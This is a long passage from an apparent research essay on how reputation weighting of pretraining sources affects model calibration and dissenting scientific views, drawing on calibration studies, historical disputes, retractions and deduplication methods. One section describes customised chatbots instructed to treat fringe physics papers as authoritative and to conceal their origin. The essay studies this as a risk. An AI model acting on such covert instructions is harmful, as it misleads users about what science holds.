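Studies of finished models show what reputation weighting would have to improve, though they can't isolate the effect of a data mixture. An early study, *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023), asked models to guess how confident the UN climate panel's scientists were in statements from the panel's reports. The highest accuracy was 47%, and models consistently overstated the scientists' confidence in statements labelled low or medium confidence. In the same researchers' 2025 tests, newer models did little better unless they could search the web.

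Part of this may come from the scale. A model that doesn't know the label and guesses near the middle will rate the weakest statements too highly, because their correct ratings are already near the bottom. The error may also arise because the panel states its tentative and firm claims in the same sober prose. If a model has learned that text in this style is usually right, giving such text extra weight could make the error worse.

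In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied untested claims. They had 26 models propose hypotheses based on the puzzles in recent preprints, and invited the preprints' authors to rate the hypotheses. The 5,259 scientists who gave usable answers rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on several qualities, including how likely it was to be true. Three AI systems (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research) then rated hypotheses on the same scale.

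No AI judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35 on any quality, which accounts for at most about 12% of the variation. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the AI ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Telling the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33. The judges came closest to the scientists when rating the probability that a hypothesis was true.

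These are opinions about untested ideas, so the study can't show which side was better calibrated. The scientists also knew that the hypotheses came from AI. But a judge that gives almost every idea the same moderately good score doesn't help much in finding the few dissenting claims that deserve attention.

Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the scientists' preferences. In both biology and social science, it agreed with a scientist 67% of the time about which hypothesis was more probable, compared with 55% for the best existing systems they tested. Further training can therefore spread out a model's ratings, but it does so by teaching the model what experts currently believe.

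*Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) examined how a model's confidence changes when it meets evidence against its view. Four models rated 12 health claims on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four of the claims were plainly false, four exaggerated a real effect, and four were reasonable but too absolute. The researchers then showed each model a counterclaim. They attributed it to one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO), and supported it with one of four kinds of evidence, from a pilot study of 24 people to a replicated trial of 8,200.

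They scored each response as

$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{\text{points moved towards the counterclaim}}{a \times e}$$

where *a* and *e* are the ranks, from 1 to 4, of the source and the evidence. These were the averages:

| Model | Plainly false | Exaggerated | Too absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Grok-3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

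Qi and Lerman describe the models as immune on the plainly false claims, because those scores are near zero. The formula makes them look smaller than they are. A model that moved one point in every condition would average only 0.27, so Llama's 0.26 is about what a one-point move each time would produce. According to the appendix, all four models moved one to two points towards a falsehood when the WHO supposedly endorsed it. (The appendix also calls some movements "backfire" that the main text counts as persuasion.)

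The study's "calibration gap" compares the confidence a model states with how concentrated its probabilities are on one answer, so it doesn't involve accuracy. The gap is inflated for Qwen because of how that model splits words into tokens. Qwen's measured certainty rarely rose above about 0.64, even when it was fully committed to an answer, so a stated confidence of 95% would automatically produce a gap of 0.31. The gap correlated only weakly with how far Qwen moved (0.18) and hardly at all with how far Llama moved (0.04).

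In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) had five models check claims against evidence from Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google. Confidence was highest when all three sources led to the same verdict, and lowest and most scattered when all three led to different ones. The models saw one source at a time, so they couldn't have been reacting to the disagreement. More likely, each source had thin or unclear evidence on the claims where the sources disagreed.

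The same experiment shows that a source's value depends on the subject. On scientific claims, Llama 3.3 70B was right 43.0% of the time with Wikipedia, 59.7% with PubMed and 61.0% with all three sources. On political claims, where PubMed's good reputation didn't help, the larger Llama 3.1 405B was right 41.5% of the time with Google alone and 32.0% with all three. Google may have had an unfair advantage, because the political claims came from a fact-checking site whose verdicts are online. A developer who gave PubMed the same high weight for every subject would be ignoring these differences between subjects.

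Other research also points to overconfidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that chatbots judged their own knowledge poorly when tested on questions with no answer yet, such as who would win the next Academy Awards. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that six of ten models systematically overstated results in a set of 4,900 summaries, often by changing cautious past-tense statements into general present-tense ones. The models were given the original text, so ignorance of the research can't explain the stronger wording.

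Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. All the models studied had also been through post-training, which has large effects of its own.

### What post-training does to calibration

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The base models each made only 38 to 104 highly confident errors, on at most 0.5% of the questions. They usually gave their wrong answers a low probability. After post-training, the models often gave near-certain probabilities to invented answers about obscure subjects. Expected calibration error rose from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral-Nemo-12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B. No published change in data mixture appears to have changed calibration error by nearly as much.

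Researchers have several explanations for models' overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who point out that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so training for high scores encourages guessing. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right. The conversational format also matters, because post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer.

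Some kinds of post-training harm calibration less than others. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-4B, whose original post-training had ended with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained copies of the model on the same tasks by imitation of example answers, more reinforcement learning, or comparison of better answers with worse ones. Imitation restored good calibration. Like pretraining, it favours probabilities that match how often each answer occurs, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model for producing the best answer every time. The training covered the same kinds of task as the tests, so the improvement may not extend to unfamiliar questions.

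Imitation can still harm calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also cites research that attributes much of the damage to instruction tuning and synthetic data. Both findings could plausibly hold if imitation teaches a model to be as confident as its examples. If AI assistants wrote those examples and never sounded unsure, the model would learn to do the same.

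Post-training can also make confidence depend more on the wording of a question. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions. The base version was well calibrated on single paraphrases, and averaging over several hardly improved its calibration. The chat version's answers varied more across paraphrases. A single phrasing of a disputed question is therefore a poor way to measure an assistant's confidence.

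Post-training can shift a model's judgements considerably even when the pretraining data stays the same. For example, Aquilina and colleagues' main experiment included two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, one post-trained to follow instructions and the other to reason step by step. The instruction version rated distress more severely than the community did on 42.3% of posts and less severely on 3.3%. The reasoning version rated it more severely on 23.2% and less severely on 14.9%.

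Confidence problems can also arise without post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models, which had no post-training, on mathematics and found that reasoning before answering still made their calibration worse.

### Telling the two causes apart

Post-training can hide a difference that came from the pretraining data. In the earlier example with 900 documents for one claim and 100 for another, the model gave the minority claim a probability of 10% without reputation weights and 3.6% with them. Suppose post-training sharpens every probability *p* into *p′* by the rule

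$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\beta}$$

With β = 3, the 10% becomes 0.14% and the 3.6% becomes 0.005%. Someone who tested only the finished assistants would see both dismiss the claim and might conclude that the reputation weights made no difference. They would also attribute the dismissal to the corpus, although it came mostly from post-training.

Post-training changes particular answers as well as sharpening the model's probabilities, so a developer can't undo its effects with a single correction, such as measuring β on ordinary questions and reversing it. A better approach is to use the base model as a reference. At least one published method already uses base models' better calibration to correct their post-trained versions.

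*The Magic Correlations* gives a rough estimate of how much of a data mixture's effect on confidence remains after fine-tuning, using benchmarks with agreed answers. For each benchmark, the study checked whether the mixtures that produced the most confident models before fine-tuning still did so afterwards. The correlation averaged 0.66 for the small models and 0.41 for the larger ones. For accuracy, it averaged 0.49 for the small models and 0.59 for the larger ones. In the larger models, the ranking by confidence was therefore less stable than the ranking by accuracy. The study's fine-tuning used only imitation, without reinforcement learning.

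Bao and colleagues found a bias that probably starts in pretraining. Scientists proposed that an expected effect was absent in only 0.8% of the papers, and all 26 models did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists proposed such a hypothesis, no model did. Base models were not consistently better than post-trained ones, which counts against post-training as the main cause. Bao and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the published record, because journals publish positive findings far more readily than null results.

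If that is right, extra weight on journals could strengthen the bias, since a null result that no journal would print may exist only in a preprint, a thesis or a blog post. Some minority positions are claims of no effect, such as that an accepted treatment does nothing or that a reported link doesn't exist. Nobody appears to have tested whether journal-heavy mixtures lower a model's confidence in such claims.

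## Dissenting scientists who were right, and who were wrong

Most of the evidence so far comes from invented facts, benchmarks and surveys. Past scientific disputes also show where real dissenters published and whether they were right. The dissenters were right in two of the four disputes below and wrong in the other two.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed peptic ulcers on stomach acid, and textbooks and specialist journals supported this view. According to *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, gastroenterologists and surgeons argued over which drugs and operations reduced acid best, while researchers studied the influence of stress, smoking and social status. In 1954 the journal *Gastroenterology* published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients that found no bacteria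 living in the stomach.

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, found curved bacteria in the stomachs of patients with gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining). They suspected, against the prevailing view, that the infection also caused ulcers. The Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected Marshall's report for its 1983 meeting, although it accepted 56 of the 67 submissions. But *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, printed a letter from each of them in June 1983 and their study of 100 patients a year later. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria, developed gastritis and described the result in the *Medical Journal of Australia* in 1985.

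In 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. The Nobel Assembly (2005) gave Marshall and Warren the prize for medicine and called their discovery "remarkable and unexpected".

### Airborne spread of COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". In a scientific brief the next day, it said that the virus spread mainly through respiratory droplets and contact. National health agencies and news outlets repeated this advice, and an article in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, still defended much of it that July.

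Scientists who study airborne particles objected almost at once. Lidia Morawska and Junji Cao argued in *Environment International* in April 2020 that the virus spreads through the air. In July, Morawska and Donald Milton repeated the argument in *Clinical Infectious Diseases*, with the support of 239 scientists. Three days later the WHO accepted that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded indoor spaces, but its public guidance didn't describe the virus as airborne until December 2021.

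### HIV and AIDS

Peter Duesberg, a virologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that HIV was harmless and that drug use and other factors caused AIDS. *Cancer Research* published the argument in March 1987, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* a longer version in February 1989. In between, *Science* ran a written debate between Duesberg and three defenders of the prevailing view. In 1983 and 1984, *Science* had published the main papers that linked the virus to AIDS.

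Duesberg was wrong to deny that HIV causes AIDS. Studies of people infected through blood products supported HIV as the cause, and deaths fell sharply after combinations of antiviral drugs became available in 1996. By then Duesberg was making the case mostly in books and less prominent journals, but it still had influence. In 2000 Duesberg joined an advisory panel set up by South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, whose government delayed drug treatment. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay caused more than 330,000 deaths.

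### The MMR vaccine and autism

In *The Lancet* on 28 February 1998, Andrew Wakefield and 12 co-authors published a study of 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. They reported that the parents or doctors of eight of the children had linked the onset of symptoms to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. They conceded that they had not proved a connection, and a commentary in the same issue criticised the study. Newspapers covered the suspected link for years.

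Large studies, also published in leading journals, soon contradicted Wakefield's paper. In 2002 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published one covering more than 537,000 Danish children. Ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation in March 2004, but *The Lancet* did not retract the paper until February 2010.

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* reports that three open models did not retreat towards "false balance" when users asked sceptical questions about climate change, vaccines or evolution. Holding firmly to the consensus is good behaviour on these subjects, but it would have been a fault on ulcers in 1984. A test that uses only settled questions can't show whether a model would be just as firm about a mistaken consensus.

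### Publisher weights applied to the four disputes

| Dispute | Where the dissent appeared | Where the prevailing view appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcers (dissenters right) | *The Lancet*, *Medical Journal of Australia* | Textbooks, specialist journals |
| Airborne COVID-19 (dissenters right) | *Environment International*, *Clinical Infectious Diseases* | WHO and national agencies, news, *JAMA* |
| HIV (dissenter wrong) | *Cancer Research*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *Science* | *Science* and most other journals |
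| MMR vaccine (dissenters wrong) | *The Lancet*, newspapers | *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, health agencies |

A filter that removed disreputable publishers would have kept the main dissenting papers in all four disputes. It would also have given Wakefield's study the same weight as Marshall and Warren's, because both appeared in *The Lancet*. A developer therefore can't use the publisher's name to favour the correct dissenters over the mistaken ones.

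The number of pages on each side matters more. Suppose a corpus from spring 2020 held 1,000 pages on how COVID-19 spreads. Of these, 940 came from official bodies, established news outlets and journals, and repeated the WHO's position. The other 60, made up of 10 journal papers and 50 blog and social media posts, said the virus was airborne. With the earlier weights of 3 for reputable publishers and 0.5 for others, the airborne side's share falls from 6% to 1.9%, even though its journal papers count three times as much as before.

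Suppose instead that the developer gave only journals the higher weight, leaving official and news pages at 1, and that 10 of the 940 pages were also journal papers. The airborne side's share would then be 5.4%. These page counts are invented, but they suggest that raising the weight of official and news pages can harm this kind of dissent more than raising the weight of journals would.

Weighting by author instead of publisher would have worked badly in two of the disputes. Duesberg was a member of the US National Academy of Sciences when his 1987 paper appeared, while Marshall was still in training in 1983. The reputation factor in Zahn and colleagues' formula would have given Duesberg, who was wrong, roughly twice the weight of Marshall, who was right.

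A weight that changed over time would have done better. Duesberg's later work moved to less prominent venues as other scientists rejected it, and official bodies adopted Marshall and Warren's view. But in the ulcer dispute, a developer would have had to wait about 11 years for such signs, and by then Marshall and Warren's view was already the majority view.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to show that reputation weighting made a language model lose a correct minority position. These four disputes can't show it either, because three of them began long before large language models existed and today's corpora are full of pages written after the outcomes were known. For example, a current model that correctly explains ulcers has learned from three decades of text that agrees on their cause rather than from two letters in *The Lancet*.

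### How often dissenters are right

The dissents above were chosen to include two that were correct and two that were wrong, so they don't show how often dissenters are right. People remember Marshall and Warren because they were proved right, and Duesberg and Wakefield because their mistakes did so much damage. Nobody keeps a list of the dissenting papers that other scientists rejected and forgot.

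The argument for protecting dissent has a similar weakness. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) note in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* that scholars have mostly used historical cases to argue over whether a scientific community does better with several rival theories or one.

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how often dissenters are right. A loosely related figure comes from a 2013 review by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, who found 363 articles in ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested an established medical practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than what it had replaced, or worse, and 138 (38%) supported it. The 40% figure is probably much higher than the share of all accepted practices that are wrong, because researchers usually test practices they doubt and a leading journal may prefer surprising results.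 It also measures how often the accepted view failed, not whether any particular dissenter had the right alternative.

A count of past dissents would also face a problem that *Hakken* (2026) describes for software that predicts discoveries. Its researchers restrict a model to what was known at some past date, then check whether the relationships it predicts appear in papers over the next ten years. They can count correct predictions and missed discoveries, but they can't reliably count wrong predictions, because something nobody has found yet may still turn out to be true.

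The same goes for dissenting claims. If *v* out of *n* claims have proved right and *u* remain unresolved, the true rate lies somewhere in the range

$$\frac{v}{n} \le \text{rate} \le \frac{v+u}{n}$$

Suppose researchers found 100 old dissenting claims, of which 4 had proved right, 56 had proved wrong and 40 were still open. The share that were right could be anywhere from 4% to 44%. In the earlier example with 900 documents against 100, weighting helped calibration only if the minority was right less than about 6.8% of the time. Because that threshold falls within the range, even a careful survey could leave a developer unable to say whether those weights helped.

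Some disputes never settle in favour of either side. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to track opinion in research on high-temperature superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures than most other superconductors. An explanation based on crystal vibrations dominated at first, but the field later split among many competing hypotheses. The favoured mechanism also varied between families of materials. A position can therefore become a minority view, or stop being one, without anyone proving it right or wrong, and a minority view across all superconductors may be the leading view for one family.

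Hallgren and colleagues avoid these problems by simulating a dispute with a known answer. Their artificial scientists choose between the oxygen theory of combustion and the older phlogiston theory, in which burning releases a substance into the air. The two theories predict the same gas uptake but opposite changes in mass, so only measurements of mass can distinguish them. In one experiment, eight scientists observed mass and eight observed gas. When the groups shared only what each theory predicted, the gas observers continued to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen.

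The COVID-19 dispute was a little like this simulation, since aerosol scientists knew things that many infectious-disease specialists didn't. A data mixture that heavily downweighted the smaller group could have removed the most useful evidence. But the researchers gave one group in the simulation the decisive evidence, whereas real dissenters often believe they have such evidence when they don't.

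### Surprising papers

Perhaps a language model could help to identify promising dissent by its own surprise at a paper. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, tested this on more than two million papers published after the training cutoffs of five open models. They used the abstract's perplexity, which for *N* tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

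A perplexity of 9 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. These were the averages for Llama 3 8B:

| Papers | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Review articles | 8.97 |
| Papers that a panel of scientists called unsurprising | 9.14 |
| Original research articles | 9.15 |
| *Physics World*'s breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |
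| *Chemical & Engineering News*' fascinating findings of 2024 | 12.19 |
| Papers behind *Nature*'s ten people of 2024 | 12.25 |
| Papers that the panel called surprising | 13.20 |

Celebrated papers and retracted papers were both harder to predict than ordinary ones, by nearly the same amount. Perplexity therefore seems to identify unusual papers without separating the good from the bad. Retracted papers may also have high perplexity for a simpler reason, such as awkward wording. Zhang and Evans argue that wording has little effect, because replacing words with synonyms changed a paper's perplexity by less than half a standard deviation.

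Where papers were published followed the same pattern. In the natural and social sciences, a one-unit increase in a paper's log perplexity multiplied its odds of appearing in the top 5% of journals, ranked by impact factor, by at least 1.72, and its odds of appearing in the bottom 5% by at least 1.65. Weighting by publisher would boost the surprising papers that persuaded a leading journal's editors and downweight the rest.

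Weighting by citations would be worse, at least early on, because more surprising papers in the top journals received fewer citations in the short term. In the arts and humanities, surprising papers were less common in the most prestigious journals and more common in the least prestigious, so weighting by publisher would penalise them more consistently in those fields.

These patterns are too weak to judge a single paper by. The correlation between perplexity and a journal's impact factor was as low as 0.04 in some models, which accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation. With over a million papers, even an effect that small is statistically significant. Only about 30 papers came from the lists of breakthroughs. The results also concern how papers were received (journals, reviews, awards and citations), and Zhang and Evans did not check which papers' claims were true.

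If developers filtered out text to which an existing model assigns low probability, they would tend to remove both celebrated and retracted papers. The remaining text would be closer to what that model already predicts.

### Retracted papers

For 12 years *The Lancet*'s reputation stood behind Wakefield's study. Even after a retraction, a corpus can still contain the paper without the notice.

*Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 in peS2o, an open corpus of scientific papers for training language models. The corpus contained an estimated 12,229 of them, about one in three. The share was 48% in health and biology. The researchers examined 145 of the papers and found no mention of the retraction anywhere in the corpus for 115 of them (79%). An early check of their method for matching papers failed, but a larger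 check found that 145 of 150 matches were correct.

Other scientists also keep citing retracted work, which gives a model more text that treats it as sound. Of 397 retracted papers that the researchers looked up in a citation database, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The median was one late citation per paper, and a single paper accounted for 637 of the 2,210 late citations. The researchers tried to find out how the citing papers used the retracted work, but their check on that step failed, so some of the citing authors may have been criticising it.

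Raising a good journal's weight can't solve this, because the journal that printed the error usually prints the retraction too. If the corpus contains the paper but not the retraction, the higher weight gives the error more influence on the model. The developer needs information about the paper itself, such as the very low verification score that Zahn and colleagues' formula gives to retracted work.

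Models are also poor at recognising retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified the articles as not retracted in 82% to 88% of cases. When they did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong.

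The models rarely made the opposite mistake. Given titles and abstracts, they falsely claimed a retraction only 28 times in a comparison set of 34,070 sound articles. They usually answered that a paper had not been retracted, which tells a user very little. If a reader thinks there is a 1% chance that an article has been retracted, a model's answer that it hasn't should lower that estimate only to about 0.8%.

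Chatbots sometimes recommend retracted papers. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. It suggested a study by the food researcher Brian Wansink that the journal had retracted in 2017. Asked about TIGIT, a protein that helps regulate the immune system, it recommended a *Journal of Clinical Investigation* paper as the "one authoritative citation" to use. The journal had retracted that paper in 2024 for falsified data. Two examples don't show how often ChatGPT makes this error. Both papers had the outward signs of quality, including peer review and dozens or hundreds of citations.

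### Bias towards well-known work

*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises large experiments in which models generating reference lists strongly favoured highly cited papers and prestigious venues. It also cites a study in which models' recommendations focused more on incremental research than on work that disrupts a field. Sociologists call the self-reinforcing advantage of already famous work the Matthew effect. A dissenting paper with few early citations would be at a disadvantage, even if a leading journal had published it.

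The experiments in *Who Gets Cited?* showed a preference for recent papers, whereas *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT preferred older ones. Both papers report a preference for highly cited work and well-known journals.

It is less clear that fame itself causes the preference. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) points out that famous papers may differ from obscure ones in content, so a correlation can't show whether a model responds to the fame or the content. It proposes putting the same papers in a prompt and changing only the labels that signal authority, though this would test the effect of prompts rather than of pretraining.

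Bao and colleagues found that models trained to reason proposed hypotheses as diverse as the human authors' own, while older-style chat models proposed hypotheses similar to one another's.

### Chatbots built on fringe physics

Reputation is most useful for text that looks scientific but that specialists would ignore. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) gave two customised versions of ChatGPT ten such papers each from viXra, a repository for views outside the scientific mainstream. One set was about gravitational waves, and the other was about the fine structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism and which physicists can measure but not yet explain.

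The chatbots were instructed to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten. On six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the fringe version 1.4. According to the fringe version's answers, detectors had picked up real signals, but these were not ripples in spacetime. Both physicists gave zero to the other fringe chatbot's answer that the fine structure constant can be derived from the best way to pack spheres. The co-authors who were not physicists said they couldn't have told the good answers from the bad without help.

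The low marks mostly show that the chatbots followed their instructions, but they can't show how ten such papers in a pretraining corpus would affect a model. The same physicists chose the papers, wrote the questions and marked the answers.

Collins and colleagues say that scientists rely on knowing what not to read, which they learn from years of contact with others in a small specialist community. Language models have no such experience. Their answers on technical subjects usually agree with mainstream science because the mainstream dominates what is online, so a change in the balance of online discussion could change them.

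This is a good argument for some kind of reputation weight. Most viXra authors are qualified scientists who can write in the standard style of scientific papers, so a filter based on style would probably let their work through, while one based on the publisher would exclude it. But the publisher is a crude substitute for the judgement that Collins and colleagues describe. AIDS researchers rejected Duesberg's argument after reading it in reputable journals, and a model could not have learned of that rejection from the journals' names.

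Collins and colleagues anticipate the objection that some viXra papers may turn out to be right. They answer that their experiment shows how someone could secretly change what a chatbot treats as science, whoever is right about the physics. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it leaves open how much weight a developer should give to claims that have a small chance of being correct.

### Models with a cutoff date

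Researchers could replay a past dispute with models trained only on text from before a set date, like the 1913 model. Several families of these models now exist. Most of the details below come from a survey in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces similar models for Polish.

| Models | Cutoff dates | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (the 1913 model described earlier) | 1913 | Books and other English text |
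| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens of historical text |
| Talkie | 1930 | 260 billion tokens of English text |
| ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT | Every year from 1999 to 2024 | Text available by each date |
| TiMaGPT | Twelve models, 2011 to 2022 | Wikipedia and news |

*SciTBERT* (2026) adds a family of yearly models trained on scientific papers, patents and web text. Each model is trained from scratch, including its tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), so even its vocabulary contains nothing from later years.

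So far, researchers have mostly tested these models on events after their training cutoff. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, measured how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were under the Talkie model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, and found that improbability began to rise shortly before the cutoff. They also asked direct questions about the events to detect leaked knowledge. A model that recalls little about any period will pass such a test easily, so they note that researchers must first check that it knows earlier history.

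Rising surprise is weak evidence of whether a model could have recognised a correct minority view, because later events involve new names and technology that make any description harder to predict, true or false. A better test would compare a claim that later proved right with a rival that later proved wrong, both written in language from before the cutoff.

Levine and colleagues suggest the harder test of whether a model could arrive at inventions and discoveries made after its cutoff, such as the helicopter or Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation. They have not reported results. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how much probability a date-limited model gives to each side of a scientific dispute that was still open at its cutoff.

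Existing models could support some of this work. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, and most geologists did not accept it until the 1960s, so the training data for Talkie and Ranke-4B ends during that dispute. The yearly ChronoGPT models have cutoffs in most of the years between Wakefield's paper and its retraction, and in the year the WHO denied that COVID-19 was airborne. No model in the table has a cutoff between 1946 and 1999, so the ulcer and HIV disputes would need new models.

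Leakage would again be a problem. Talkie can reproduce some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, even though its developers tried to remove later text. The models are also small or trained on little text by current standards, and may not be capable enough to give meaningful answers about a technical dispute. Isolating the effect of reputation would still require the matched pair of models described earlier, both with the same cutoff date.

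## Weighting methods that keep dissenting evidence

Developers can keep some of the benefit of reputation weights while losing less dissenting evidence if they soften the weights, correct for copying, or judge claims instead of publishers. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested any of these methods on a model's answers to contested questions. Most of the evidence comes from work on related problems, such as balancing languages in a corpus or removing duplicate pages.

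### Softer weights

The simplest change is to raise every weight to a power *α* between 0 and 1, which makes source *i*'s share

$$s_i = \frac{w_i^{\alpha} n_i}{\sum_j w_j^{\alpha} n_j}$$

Raising the weights to a power of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a power of 0 makes them all equal. In the example with 900 documents for claim A and 100 for claim B, weights of 3 and 0.5 gave B 3.6% of the total weight. A power of 0.5 changes those weights to 1.73 and 0.71, which raises B's share to 5.5%, compared with 10% without any weighting.

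Softening the weights also increases the relative weight of junk. A page from a reputable publisher that counted six times as much as spam from an obscure site now counts only 2.4 times as much. Softening can't restore text that the developer has removed, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. It also has no effect when the developer uses the weights only to rank documents, because raising them to a positive power doesn't change their order. Zahn and colleagues used their weights this way, training on the top 70% of examples and discarding the rest.

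Developers already balance languages and dialects by raising the amount of text in each language to a power below one, so that small languages appear more often than they otherwise would. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) and *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026) describe this method. *UniMax* (2023) warns that there may be no power that balances the larger languages well without repeating the smallest ones so often that the model overfits to them.

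The evidence for looser selection is mixed on ordinary measures of quality. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) trained models with 100 million parameters on general web text mixed with high-scoring pages. A strict quality threshold worked best at first, but a looser one did better after 5 billion tokens. Strict thresholds leave little text to train on. The top 1% of pages held only 132 million tokens, which would have to be repeated 19 times to supply 2.5 billion.

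*Olmo 3* reports contrary evidence. When its developers cut a pool of a trillion tokens to 250 billion, repeating the top 5% of pages worked better than using the top 25% once each. Including the top 5% three times, for example, would leave room for only another 10% of the pool, so the corpus would contain fewer distinct pages. Neither experiment measured which views the models could report.

### Counting independent reports

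Collapsing copies into one document would count an agency story once, however many newspapers printed it. Suppose 900 documents support claim A and 100 support claim B. If 600 of the documents for A are reprints of 50 agency stories and none of the documents for B are copies, collapsing the reprints raises B's share from 10% to 22%. Collapsing also reduces the weight of junk, since a hoax copied to 1,000 sites counts as a single page.

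Ordinary deduplication already does part of this. The developers of *Olmo 3* started with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left 9.8 billion. To find near-copies, developers usually break each document into short runs of words or characters and measure the overlap between the two sets:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so a method called MinHash summarises each document as a short list of numbers. In the version that Alrashed and Orabona (2025) describe in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, the list has 14 groups of eight numbers, and the software compares two documents only if they match on a whole group. The probability of that is

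$$1 - (1 - J^8)^{14}$$

which is 92% for an overlap of 0.8, 5% for 0.5 and 0.1% for 0.3. The software then treats a pair as duplicates only if its estimated overlap is above 0.8. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) sets a similar limit on how much editing it would take to turn one document into the other.

The overlap between reprints of a news story often falls far below such limits. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) had people trace front-page articles in old American newspapers to their original stories. Of the 14,211 articles in the test set, 8,046 appeared only once, and the other 6,165 came from 1,236 originals. Because local editors shortened stories and scanning introduced errors, two printings of the same story shared an average of only 23% of their five-word sequences.

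Hashing (the family of methods that includes MinHash) scored 73.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement with the human grouping. Neural networks that compare whole articles scored 91.5 and 93.7. The one that needs less compute processed 10 million articles in under 12 hours on one graphics card. At that rate, *Olmo 3*'s 9.7 billion remaining documents would take about 11,400 hours, roughly 5% of the time its smaller model spent in pretraining, though on different hardware.

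Rewritten stories are harder to match than shortened ones. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which prepares claims for training a fact-checking model, reports that MinHash misses paraphrases, so it also removes any claim too close in meaning to one it has kept. That suits a list of claims, but in papers on a scientific dispute it would delete replications, because two laboratories that independently get the same result will describe it in similar terms. Silcock and colleagues' definition of duplicates is more useful for this purpose. They count articles as duplicates if they come from the same original, and keep separate articles about the same event.

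Deduplication can also interfere with publisher weights. *Olmo 3* kept the most recently crawled copy in each group of near-copies. If that copy is on a scraper site, a newspaper's story gets the scraper's low weight.

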